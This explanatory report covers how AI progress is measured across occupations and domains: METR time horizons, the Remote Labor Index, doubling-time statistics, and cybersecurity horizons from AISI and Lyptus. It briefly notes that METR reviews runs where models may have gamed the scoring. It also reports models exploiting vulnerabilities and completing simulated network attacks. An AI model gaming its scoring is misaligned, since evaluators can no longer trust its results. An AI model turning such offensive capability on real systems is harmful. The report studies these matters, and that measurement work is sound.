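# How AI progress differs across occupations and kinds of task

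## The question and the measures it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now carry out many kinds of paid work from start to finish, but their success rate varies greatly with the kind of work. Software is among their strongest fields. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed an estimate that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the best models had reached tasks that take a person about a working week.

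Results are quite different for freelance design and media work. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested a newer and stronger Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, on real commissions such as floor plans, 3D models and advertising videos. Human evaluators judged 15.8% of the model's deliverables to be at least as good as the work of the professional the client had paid, and no system had scored higher (*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

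The length of the work does not explain the difference. The median project in the freelance test takes a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, the data company that built the test with the Center. Opus 4.6, which is estimated to complete half of 12-hour software tasks, completed 4.17% of the freelance projects. Grading may explain some of the gap, since automatic checks score most of the software tasks while people compare each freelance deliverable with a professional's. Even so, the gap is large, and it is hard to predict from these two results what AI will be able to do in each field in 2028. AI performance in design may trail performance in programming by a fixed interval and reach programming's present level on a predictable date. Or it may be improving more slowly and falling further behind every year.

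### Occupations, tasks and domains

An occupation is a category of job, such as graphic designer or paralegal, and a task is a piece of work that someone in the job does. The standard American inventory of both is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. It covers 923 occupations, sorted into broad job families such as Legal or Management. Each occupation has a list of task statements, with more than 19,000 across all occupations. O*NET links these statements to over 2,000 detailed work activities, which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones. Researchers who know how well AI performs these activities can use the links to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI can do.

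A task statement in O*NET describes a recurring duty, with no fixed beginning or length. People who test AI need something narrower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task when each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

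A domain is a kind of work that draws on similar skills and tools, such as software engineering or graphic design. Domains cut across occupations. A graphic designer works mostly in visual design but also writes to clients and may keep the accounts in a spreadsheet, so an AI system could be good at one part of the job and poor at another. (The designers of O*NET use the word differently, for categories of information about a job such as Abilities, as the National Academies explain.)

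The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measured how often its agents completed parts of its own research work unaided. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed about 75% of the complex coding jobs for inference, the running of a finished model. An outsider might class both as "AI research". A single figure for a domain averages over differences like this one, so it changes when a tester changes the mix of tasks.

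### Agents, benchmarks and frontier models

A language model takes in text or images and produces an output. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety ran Fable 5 inside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It allowed up to 24 hours per project and had another agent criticise each deliverable until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. The Center describes this scaffolding as stronger than what earlier models had, so scores can rise from one year to the next because of the scaffold as well as the model.

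A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers can use it to compare models released years apart, though the tasks are somewhat unrealistic. METR said in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that it expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same domain. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and developers can easily train models on such tasks.

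A frontier model is among the best available when it comes out. Companies also release small, cheap models, so a trend line through all models would reflect pricing decisions as well as progress. As a working rule, METR keeps a model only if it scores higher than every earlier model in the comparison. The rule can select different models in different domains when it is applied to one benchmark at a time, because a model that sets a record in mathematics may be ordinary at operating a desktop.

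### Time horizons

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because scores on existing benchmarks were hard to relate to the work people do. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

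OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon largely reflects a division between tasks the agent does reliably and tasks it cannot do.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, so they take about as long as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time. This is one reason METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work.

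Measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The expanded task set that METR (2026) published that January had 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Testers had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the other 26. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came with a new set of much longer tasks.

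### Completion rates

A completion rate is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system finishes to a stated standard. The freelance test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika et al. (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index* to find out how far gains on research-oriented benchmarks carried over into paid work. It consists of 240 projects in 23 kinds of freelance work, according to *Remote Labor Index*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its completion rate is called the automation rate, the share of projects on which the system's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. Fable 5's rate of 15.8% is 38 of the 240 projects.

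One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, along with photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted it. The automation rate therefore counts it as a failure, the same as if the model had submitted nothing. This means AI work in a domain can improve a good deal before the domain's completion rate changes.

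Completion rates can be turned into time horizons, and domains compared in hours, only where longer tasks are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled person but the models can't do it, while they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR had the same problem with questions about videos, where the length of the video barely affected the chance of a right answer, and left those benchmarks out of its main comparison. Some domains therefore have a time horizon and others have only a percentage, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two.

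### Two hypotheses about the gap

The offset between two domains is the gap between them at one moment, stated as a ratio of time horizons or as months of lag. A domain's growth rate is how fast its measure rises with model release date. For time horizons, the growth rate is usually stated as a doubling time, the number of months it takes the best systems' horizon to double.

Under the shared-rate hypothesis, all domains have the same growth rate and differ only in their offsets. A lagging domain is then a fixed number of months behind the leading domain and will follow the same path. Under the separate-rates hypothesis, growth rates differ, so the gap widens or closes over time.

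As an invented example, suppose the horizon in programming is 16 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon in bookkeeping is 15 minutes. The ratio is 64, which is six doublings, so bookkeeping is 24 months behind. Two years later, programming has reached 1,024 hours, and bookkeeping's horizon depends entirely on its own doubling time.

| Doubling time in bookkeeping | Bookkeeping horizon after two years | Programming horizon divided by bookkeeping horizon | Months behind |
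|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 hours | 64 | 24 |
| 8 months | 2 hours | 512 | 36 |
| 2 months | 1,024 hours | 1 | 0 |

All three rows start from the same offset. A test of both domains on the starting date, however careful, could not tell them apart.

The lag between two domains is "a fixed number of months" only while their shared rate of progress is steady. Kwa, West and colleagues found that software horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A 64-fold gap between horizons is 42 months of progress at a seven-month doubling time and 24 months at a four-month one. If every domain speeds up together, the lag in months shrinks while the ratio between horizons stays the same, and a reader who looks only at the lag could wrongly conclude that the domain that is behind is catching up.

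Domains could also fall into several groups, with a shared rate of progress within each. One plausible dividing line is how easily a computer can check the result. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The central question about METR's November results is how far progress on checkable work carries over to other work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. There is a similar doubt about benchmarks in general. METR wrote in 2025 that it did not know whether real tasks differ from benchmark tasks by a constant factor or in their rate of progress. These are the same two hypotheses, applied to real work in one domain and the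 benchmark tasks that imitate it.

### Evidence that would separate them

If AI improves at the same rate in every domain, the domains should appear as parallel lines on a chart where each doubling takes up the same height. If each domain has its own rate, the lines should spread apart or converge. If groups of domains share rates, the lines within each group should be parallel, but the slope should differ between groups. Drawing these lines requires scores for models from many release dates, tested on the same tasks under similar conditions.

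Small differences in growth rate also take a long time to detect. After one year, a domain that doubles every four months is ahead of one that doubles every five by a factor of only about 1.5, while the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate spans a factor of 12. A finding that two domains "improve at similar rates" may therefore mean only that the data could not have shown a difference.

Growth rates have one advantage over offsets. If testers overstate every human time by the same proportion, all the horizons move together and the doubling time does not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons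 by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

Hours may also be an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If other domains behave the same way, a lagging domain moving through the easy range would seem to be catching up with a leading one already past it, even if the underlying improvement were the same in both. Percentages are uneven as well, because they cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a domain near either end has less room to show progress than one in the middle.

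An error that grows over time is more dangerous because it can be mistaken for progress. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. For two newer models, its estimates of the success rate were two to three times too high. If the Center had relied on the judge, AI would have appeared to be improving at freelance work much faster than it was.

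The choice of domains also affects how fast progress appears. METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would overrepresent fast-moving domains. It noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly leave out. Progress is even harder to measure in work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR staff graded models' attempts to design new evaluations, the best grade rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. These grades show progress but can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

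## How growth rates are estimated and compared

Researchers estimate doubling times by fitting a curve to AI models' successes and failures on tasks. The estimate depends on both how fast the models are improving and how strongly task length affects their chance of success. Two domains in which success rates rise equally fast can therefore have very different doubling times.

### From success rates to a doubling time

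The calculation starts from the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance gives odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0 at 50%, about 0.4 at 60% and about 1.4 at 80%. Unlike a percentage, the log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight-line trend can continue indefinitely.

The simplest equation for a domain is:

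log-odds of success = a + d × release date + b × log10(task length)

Release date is in years, and task length is the time a skilled person needs. Length enters as a base-10 logarithm, so b is the change in the log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times longer. Where longer tasks are harder for AI, b is negative, and its absolute value is the success-duration slope. The coefficient d is the rise in log-odds for models released a year later, at the same task length. The constant a sets the starting level.

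At the 50% time horizon the log-odds are 0. Setting the left side to 0 and solving for task length gives:

log10(time horizon) = (a + d × release date) / |b|

Here |b| is b without its minus sign. Each year adds d / |b| to the logarithm of the horizon. Doubling any number adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm, so:

doubling time in years = 0.301 × |b| / d

The 80% horizon has the same doubling time. It is shorter than the 50% horizon by a constant factor if b is the same for old and new models.

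In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers fitted a separate curve to each model, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons, plotted against release date. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This interval is much narrower than those around individual horizons because a task set that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together and hardly changes the line's slope.

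In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) applied the single equation above to workers' ratings of AI answers to text-based job tasks. When they let b vary with release date, they found no significant change. For software, METR (2026) reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model. A constant slope is therefore a reasonable assumption within each domain, but the two domains' slopes differ greatly.

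### Why doubling times from different domains do not compare

Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 across their text tasks and −1.08 when they re-estimated it from METR's software data. METR's own estimate, averaged over individual models, is about 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, or about 2 per tenfold increase. The two software figures may differ because a single curve fitted to weak and strong models together is flatter than the curve for any one of them.

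Suppose that the log-odds of success on a task of a given length rise by the same amount, d = 0.36, each year in every case. The success rate then rises by roughly d × p × (1 − p) a year, where p is the current rate. At a success rate of 60%, the yearly gain is 0.36 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 9 percentage points.

| Slope b | Doubling time | Yearly gain near 60% success | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
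|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 2.7 months | 9 points | about 136,000 |
| −1.08 | 10.8 months | 9 points | 19 |
| −2 | 20 months | 9 points | 5 |

On a chart of success rate against task length, progress lifts the whole curve. The same lift moves the point where the curve crosses 50% a little to the right if the curve is steep, but very far if it is nearly flat. Mertens and colleagues warn that a tiny lift to an almost flat curve would produce an extremely short doubling time while adding almost no automation, so they prefer to measure progress by the yearly change in success rates.

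Comparing doubling times can be misleading. In the survey, the best models had a d of 0.41 and a doubling time of 2.7 months. In software, a four-month doubling time means three doublings a year, and at 0.6 log-odds per doubling, d is about 1.8. Even at the older seven-month pace, d is about 1.0. So although the text tasks have the shorter doubling time, success on software tasks of a given length has been rising at least twice as fast in log-odds.

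A time horizon may not be worth calculating from the survey because its slope is so flat. METR left a benchmark out of its main cross-domain comparison if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. The survey's slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.08 per doubling, which is less than a third of METR's cutoff.

Researchers cannot measure the slope on many benchmarks because only one overall score is published for each model, with no breakdown by task length. For these benchmarks, METR assumed its own average slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score. It tested this method on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark for which it also had detailed results. The true slope there was much steeper than 0.6, and the method made horizons appear to grow faster than they had. This error follows from the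 formula, in which too small a value of |b| gives too short a doubling time.

A short doubling time on a flat curve can still mean that AI is becoming able to do much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues describe a task as a chain of dependent steps in which one fatal error ruins the result. In some domains, a task that takes ten times as long may contain ten times as many dependent steps, while in others it may contain fewer than twice as many. If AI models learn to sustain longer chains at the same pace in every domain, horizons will double several times faster in the second kind. The faster doubling there comes from how the work is organised, not from faster improvement in the models.

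Comparing d between domains can also mislead, because if tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty in one domain, its curve will be flatter and its d smaller, even if the models' underlying ability grows just as fast. In the chain-of-steps account, this extra variation shrinks b and d in the same proportion, so the doubling time doesn't change. A fair comparison between domains should therefore use both d and the doubling time.

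### Turning a ratio into months

If two domains have the same doubling time and their horizons can be compared, the ratio of those horizons gives the time lag between the domains, as in the bookkeeping example. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if each doubling takes four months.

The lag between two domains is not very sensitive to errors in the ratio of their time horizons. METR found that horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, which corresponds to a lag of 21 to 27 months.

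Whom testers time can also create an apparent gap between domains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintain it. If testers timed outsiders in one domain and insiders in another, that difference alone could add or remove 9 to 17 months of apparent lag, assuming a four-month doubling time.

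If one domain's horizon doubles every four months and another's every eight, the ratio between them doubles every eight months, because the first grows fourfold in that time while the second grows twofold. The slower domain's lag in months can be measured in two ways. If it starts 50-fold behind, its horizon today equals the faster domain's horizon 23 months ago. This backward-looking lag grows by half a month every month. The forward-looking lag is the time the slower domain would need, at its own pace, to reach the faster domain's present level, which is 45 months. Estimating when AI will do design work as well as it now does programming requires the forward-looking lag, which depends on the doubling time in design.

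### How the choice of scale changes a ranking

Where a domain has only a completion rate, the comparison depends on how one measures a change in a percentage. For example, AI's completion rate might rise from 2% to 6% in one domain and from 50% to 70% in another over the same year.

| Measure of progress | From 2% to 6% | From 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 4 | 20 |
| New success rate divided by old | 3.0 | 1.4 |
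| Rise in log-odds | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| Reduction in failures | 4% | 40% |

The first domain is ahead on the ratio of success rates and on log-odds, while the second is ahead on percentage points and on the reduction in failures. All four measures are valid, but they answer different questions. An employer with 100 projects to hand over cares about percentage points, because AI can finish 20 more of the projects in the second domain and only 4 more in the first. A forecaster may care more about log-odds, because under the equation above they rise in a straight line while the percentage follows an S-shaped curve. With d at 0.36, a domain at 2% gains less than 1 point a year, a domain at 50% gains 9, and a domain at 95% gains less than 2. The success rate in a lagging domain can therefore barely move and then rise quickly without any change in the underlying rate.

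Log-odds also magnify chance differences between scores near 0% or 100%. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so a model that completes 5 of them scores about 2%. Completing one more would raise its log-odds by 0.19, but a model that had completed 120 would gain only 0.02 from one more.

### Floors, ceilings and changing tests

A benchmark has a floor below which it cannot measure ability. Two models that both score zero may differ greatly in ability, and the first measured success may follow years of undetected improvement. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because guessing among five answers scores 20% on average. METR corrects for this by adding the chance of a lucky guess to its equation.

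The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because some tasks are broken or have a wrong answer on record. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which flawed tasks limit every model to 98%. Every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed.

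Occasional failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon while lowering its 80% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve flatter. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curve shapes changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of up to about 1.5.

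This kind of problem is worst for the newest models, whose horizons are closest to the lengths of the longest tasks in the set, so it can distort growth rates as well as individual horizon estimates. Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistaken penalty that made the curves too flat. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, so the error had slightly exaggerated growth. Errors in human times may also exaggerate growth. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so the tasks recorded as longest probably include many overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

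The longest tasks in METR's set are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and METR argues that over such a wide range, even errors that grow with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much. It is less sure about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because the times for most of its longer tasks are estimates. Such errors could distort the doubling time much more on a benchmark in another domain whose tasks all take between ten minutes and two hours.

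Changes to the tests also affect the estimates. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software, the estimated horizons shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR also found that leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, while most other models' horizons moved by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

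Conditions vary even more on public leaderboards, where developers submit results from different scaffolds. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small practice set, checks that the model had enough compute, and has people review runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring. If one domain's scores come from tests like these and another's come from a leaderboard, part of any difference in their growth rates may be due to how the models were tested.

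### Whether human time converts evenly into difficulty

The equation at the start of this section uses the logarithm of task length, so it treats every tenfold increase in length as the same increase in difficulty. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found in October 2026 that this assumption fails for METR's software tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. They used item-response theory, a method from exam design that infers how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. They then fitted one flexible curve, shared by all AI systems, to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI.

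Outside the flat stretch, the curve is close to a straight line. To check that the flat stretch was not an artifact of the fit, Fithian and Nguyen predicted results on groups of tasks they had held back. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

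The correction therefore matters little for software today. But other domains may not have a flat stretch, and the straight line may not continue in software beyond the longest tasks now available. Fithian and Nguyen suggest checking in any new domain whether the time a task takes humans predicts AI success at all, and whether multiplying that time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty.

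Fithian and Nguyen's work also supports METR's trend. Item-response theory gives each AI system an ability score that does not depend on hours. When Fithian and Nguyen shifted and stretched these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. So the chart may accurately record rising ability at software tasks even where the hours on its axis are wrong.

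### Whether capability has a natural unit

This kind of ability score measures the odds of success on a particular set of tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no such score can show how much better one AI model is than another. A good scale would have equal intervals, as Celsius does, so one more unit would always mean the same improvement. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Test scores can rank people or AI models without measuring the gaps between them.

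Time horizons may not escape this problem, even though hours have a true zero and two hours are twice one hour. Lewis points out that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks solved, with the horizon doubling about every 6 percentage points. The same results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as percentages and exponential progress when plotted as hours. Taking hours literally also leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single upgrade would count as a larger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

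Lewis suggests that exponential growth in horizons may reflect steady growth in ability, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

METR defends the time horizon on practical grounds. It puts little weight on any single model's horizon and more on the long-run trend and the date when that trend reaches tasks of one working month. A forecast in hours can prove right or wrong even if hours are not the true unit of capability. However, it does not show how useful the models will be by then, and METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Lewis regards economic measures, such as what customers will pay, as the least bad summary because people care about them directly.

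The objection weakens some comparisons between domains more than others. The claim that design is improving as fast as software compares the sizes of improvements, so it requires a scale with equal intervals. To claim that design is now where software was two years ago, one needs only a common standard for judging that the two levels match, such as task lengths timed with similar people. If design is still two years behind in 2028, the lag has held steady whether the chart shows hours, logarithms of hours or any other scale that keeps the levels in the same order.

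## Time horizons in software, cybersecurity, mathematics and driving

Software has the longest record of time horizons, most of it from METR's measurements. METR published its current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Its 228 tasks come from two collections of software and research problems, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from a batch of very short software tasks. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result. According to Fithian and Nguyen, the tasks fall into 79 families of closely related problems. METR gives tasks in large families less weight so that many variants of one problem don't dominate the estimate. People typically made about four timed attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid time measurement and used an expert's estimate.

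### Doubling times in software

METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its older set of tasks. Some of the others were no longer available, and the earliest, such as GPT-2, would have needed a different scaffold. The trend since 2019 therefore combines old scores for early models with new scores for later ones.

| Models included | Doubling time, older set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
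|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, but the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth. On the new task set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from a little over two and a quarter hours to more than three and a half. Lower estimates for the earlier models and a higher one for the later model make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time moved by a fifth even though about two thirds of the tasks in the new set were also in the old one. A difference of that size between software and another domain, measured on entirely different tasks, would therefore be weak evidence that their rates of progress differ.

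Fithian and Nguyen found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The GPT-4 models have horizons of about 3.5 minutes on the new set of tasks, near the bottom of that range, so some of the growth since 2023 took place within it. Models may have crossed the range quickly without improving any faster than before. This can't explain the pace in 2025, however. In METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, all above 30 minutes.

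*METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of the January figures, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027, as developers could no longer expand reinforcement learning quickly. METR's November update showed a doubling time of 3.6 months, as Faisal reports from an article in The Information, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

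### How far to trust the software figures

The horizon of a single model is much less certain than the trend. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR says its intervals have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record. METR's intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

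The longest time horizons are hard to measure for a different reason. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The warning about readings above 16 hours came in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

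Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest measurements in November, which showed that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Progress was near the top of that range, though on a different set of tasks. METR had earlier extrapolated from the long-run trend that models would reach 167 hours, or a working month, in 2030. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, which would take a little over seven months at the current pace.

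Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. If the estimators gave twice the true time for only the longest tasks, they would add one false doubling of the time horizon, or 3.6 months of apparent progress.

According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can score either kind of work.

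### Benchmark software and real software work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored by an algorithm. OpenAI reported something similar in November. According to Faisal, the company's models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

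These findings concern the level of performance, but real work may also improve more slowly than benchmark work. The most direct evidence comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the author and investor Ramez Naam, which uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, the real-work horizon at an 80% success rate was about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. If this is right, real work and benchmark work have different growth rates even within one domain.

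The evidence for a difference in rates is thin, however. It covers about four months at one company. Naam also lacked METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. And, as Naam discusses, an 80% threshold is very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible as written, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon could be minutes long however capable it was. Impossible requests could account for much of the gap in level, but they could not by themselves widen it unless employees began making more of them.

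### Cybersecurity

Two groups have measured time horizons in offensive cybersecurity, or breaking into computer systems. One is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks in which models must find and exploit weaknesses, using skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

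In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for models released since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. AISI fits its trend to a small number of models, and it had even fewer for the earlier estimate, so several strong releases together can change the slope considerably. The difference between the estimates therefore doesn't mean that progress became nearly twice as fast in three months. Leaving out any single model, however, only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

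Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially beat the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not say by how much because its tasks were not enough to show where either model would start to fail. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI did not know whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

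Simulated attacks on whole company networks provided a rougher check. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks were small and had no defenders, and the attacker started with a foothold.

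The second group is Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit. It grew out of Sean Peters's project *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), which applied METR's method to five cybersecurity benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. In mid-2025 Peters found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and that horizons were doubling about every five months. The tests were single-shot, which Peters acknowledged as a limitation in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

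Lyptus then ran a larger study with ten security professionals, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*. The study used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had reached about three hours.

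The time horizon rose thirtyfold in roughly eight months, from 6 minutes to three hours. At a 5.7-month doubling time, it should have grown less than threefold, so most of the increase must come from changes in the tasks and the testing. The doubling time hardly changed between the two studies, which suggests that a new test design can shift a domain's apparent time horizon about tenfold with little effect on its growth rate.

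### Comparing cybersecurity with software

The published doubling times come from tests with different rules, including different success thresholds and different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Success threshold | Token limit per task | Earlier or long-run doubling time | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 50% | High enough for results to level off | 6.4 months since 2019 | 2.9 months since 2024 |
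| AISI, cybersecurity | 80% | 2.5 million | 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, cybersecurity | 50% | 2 million | 9.8 months since 2019 | 5.7 months since 2024 |

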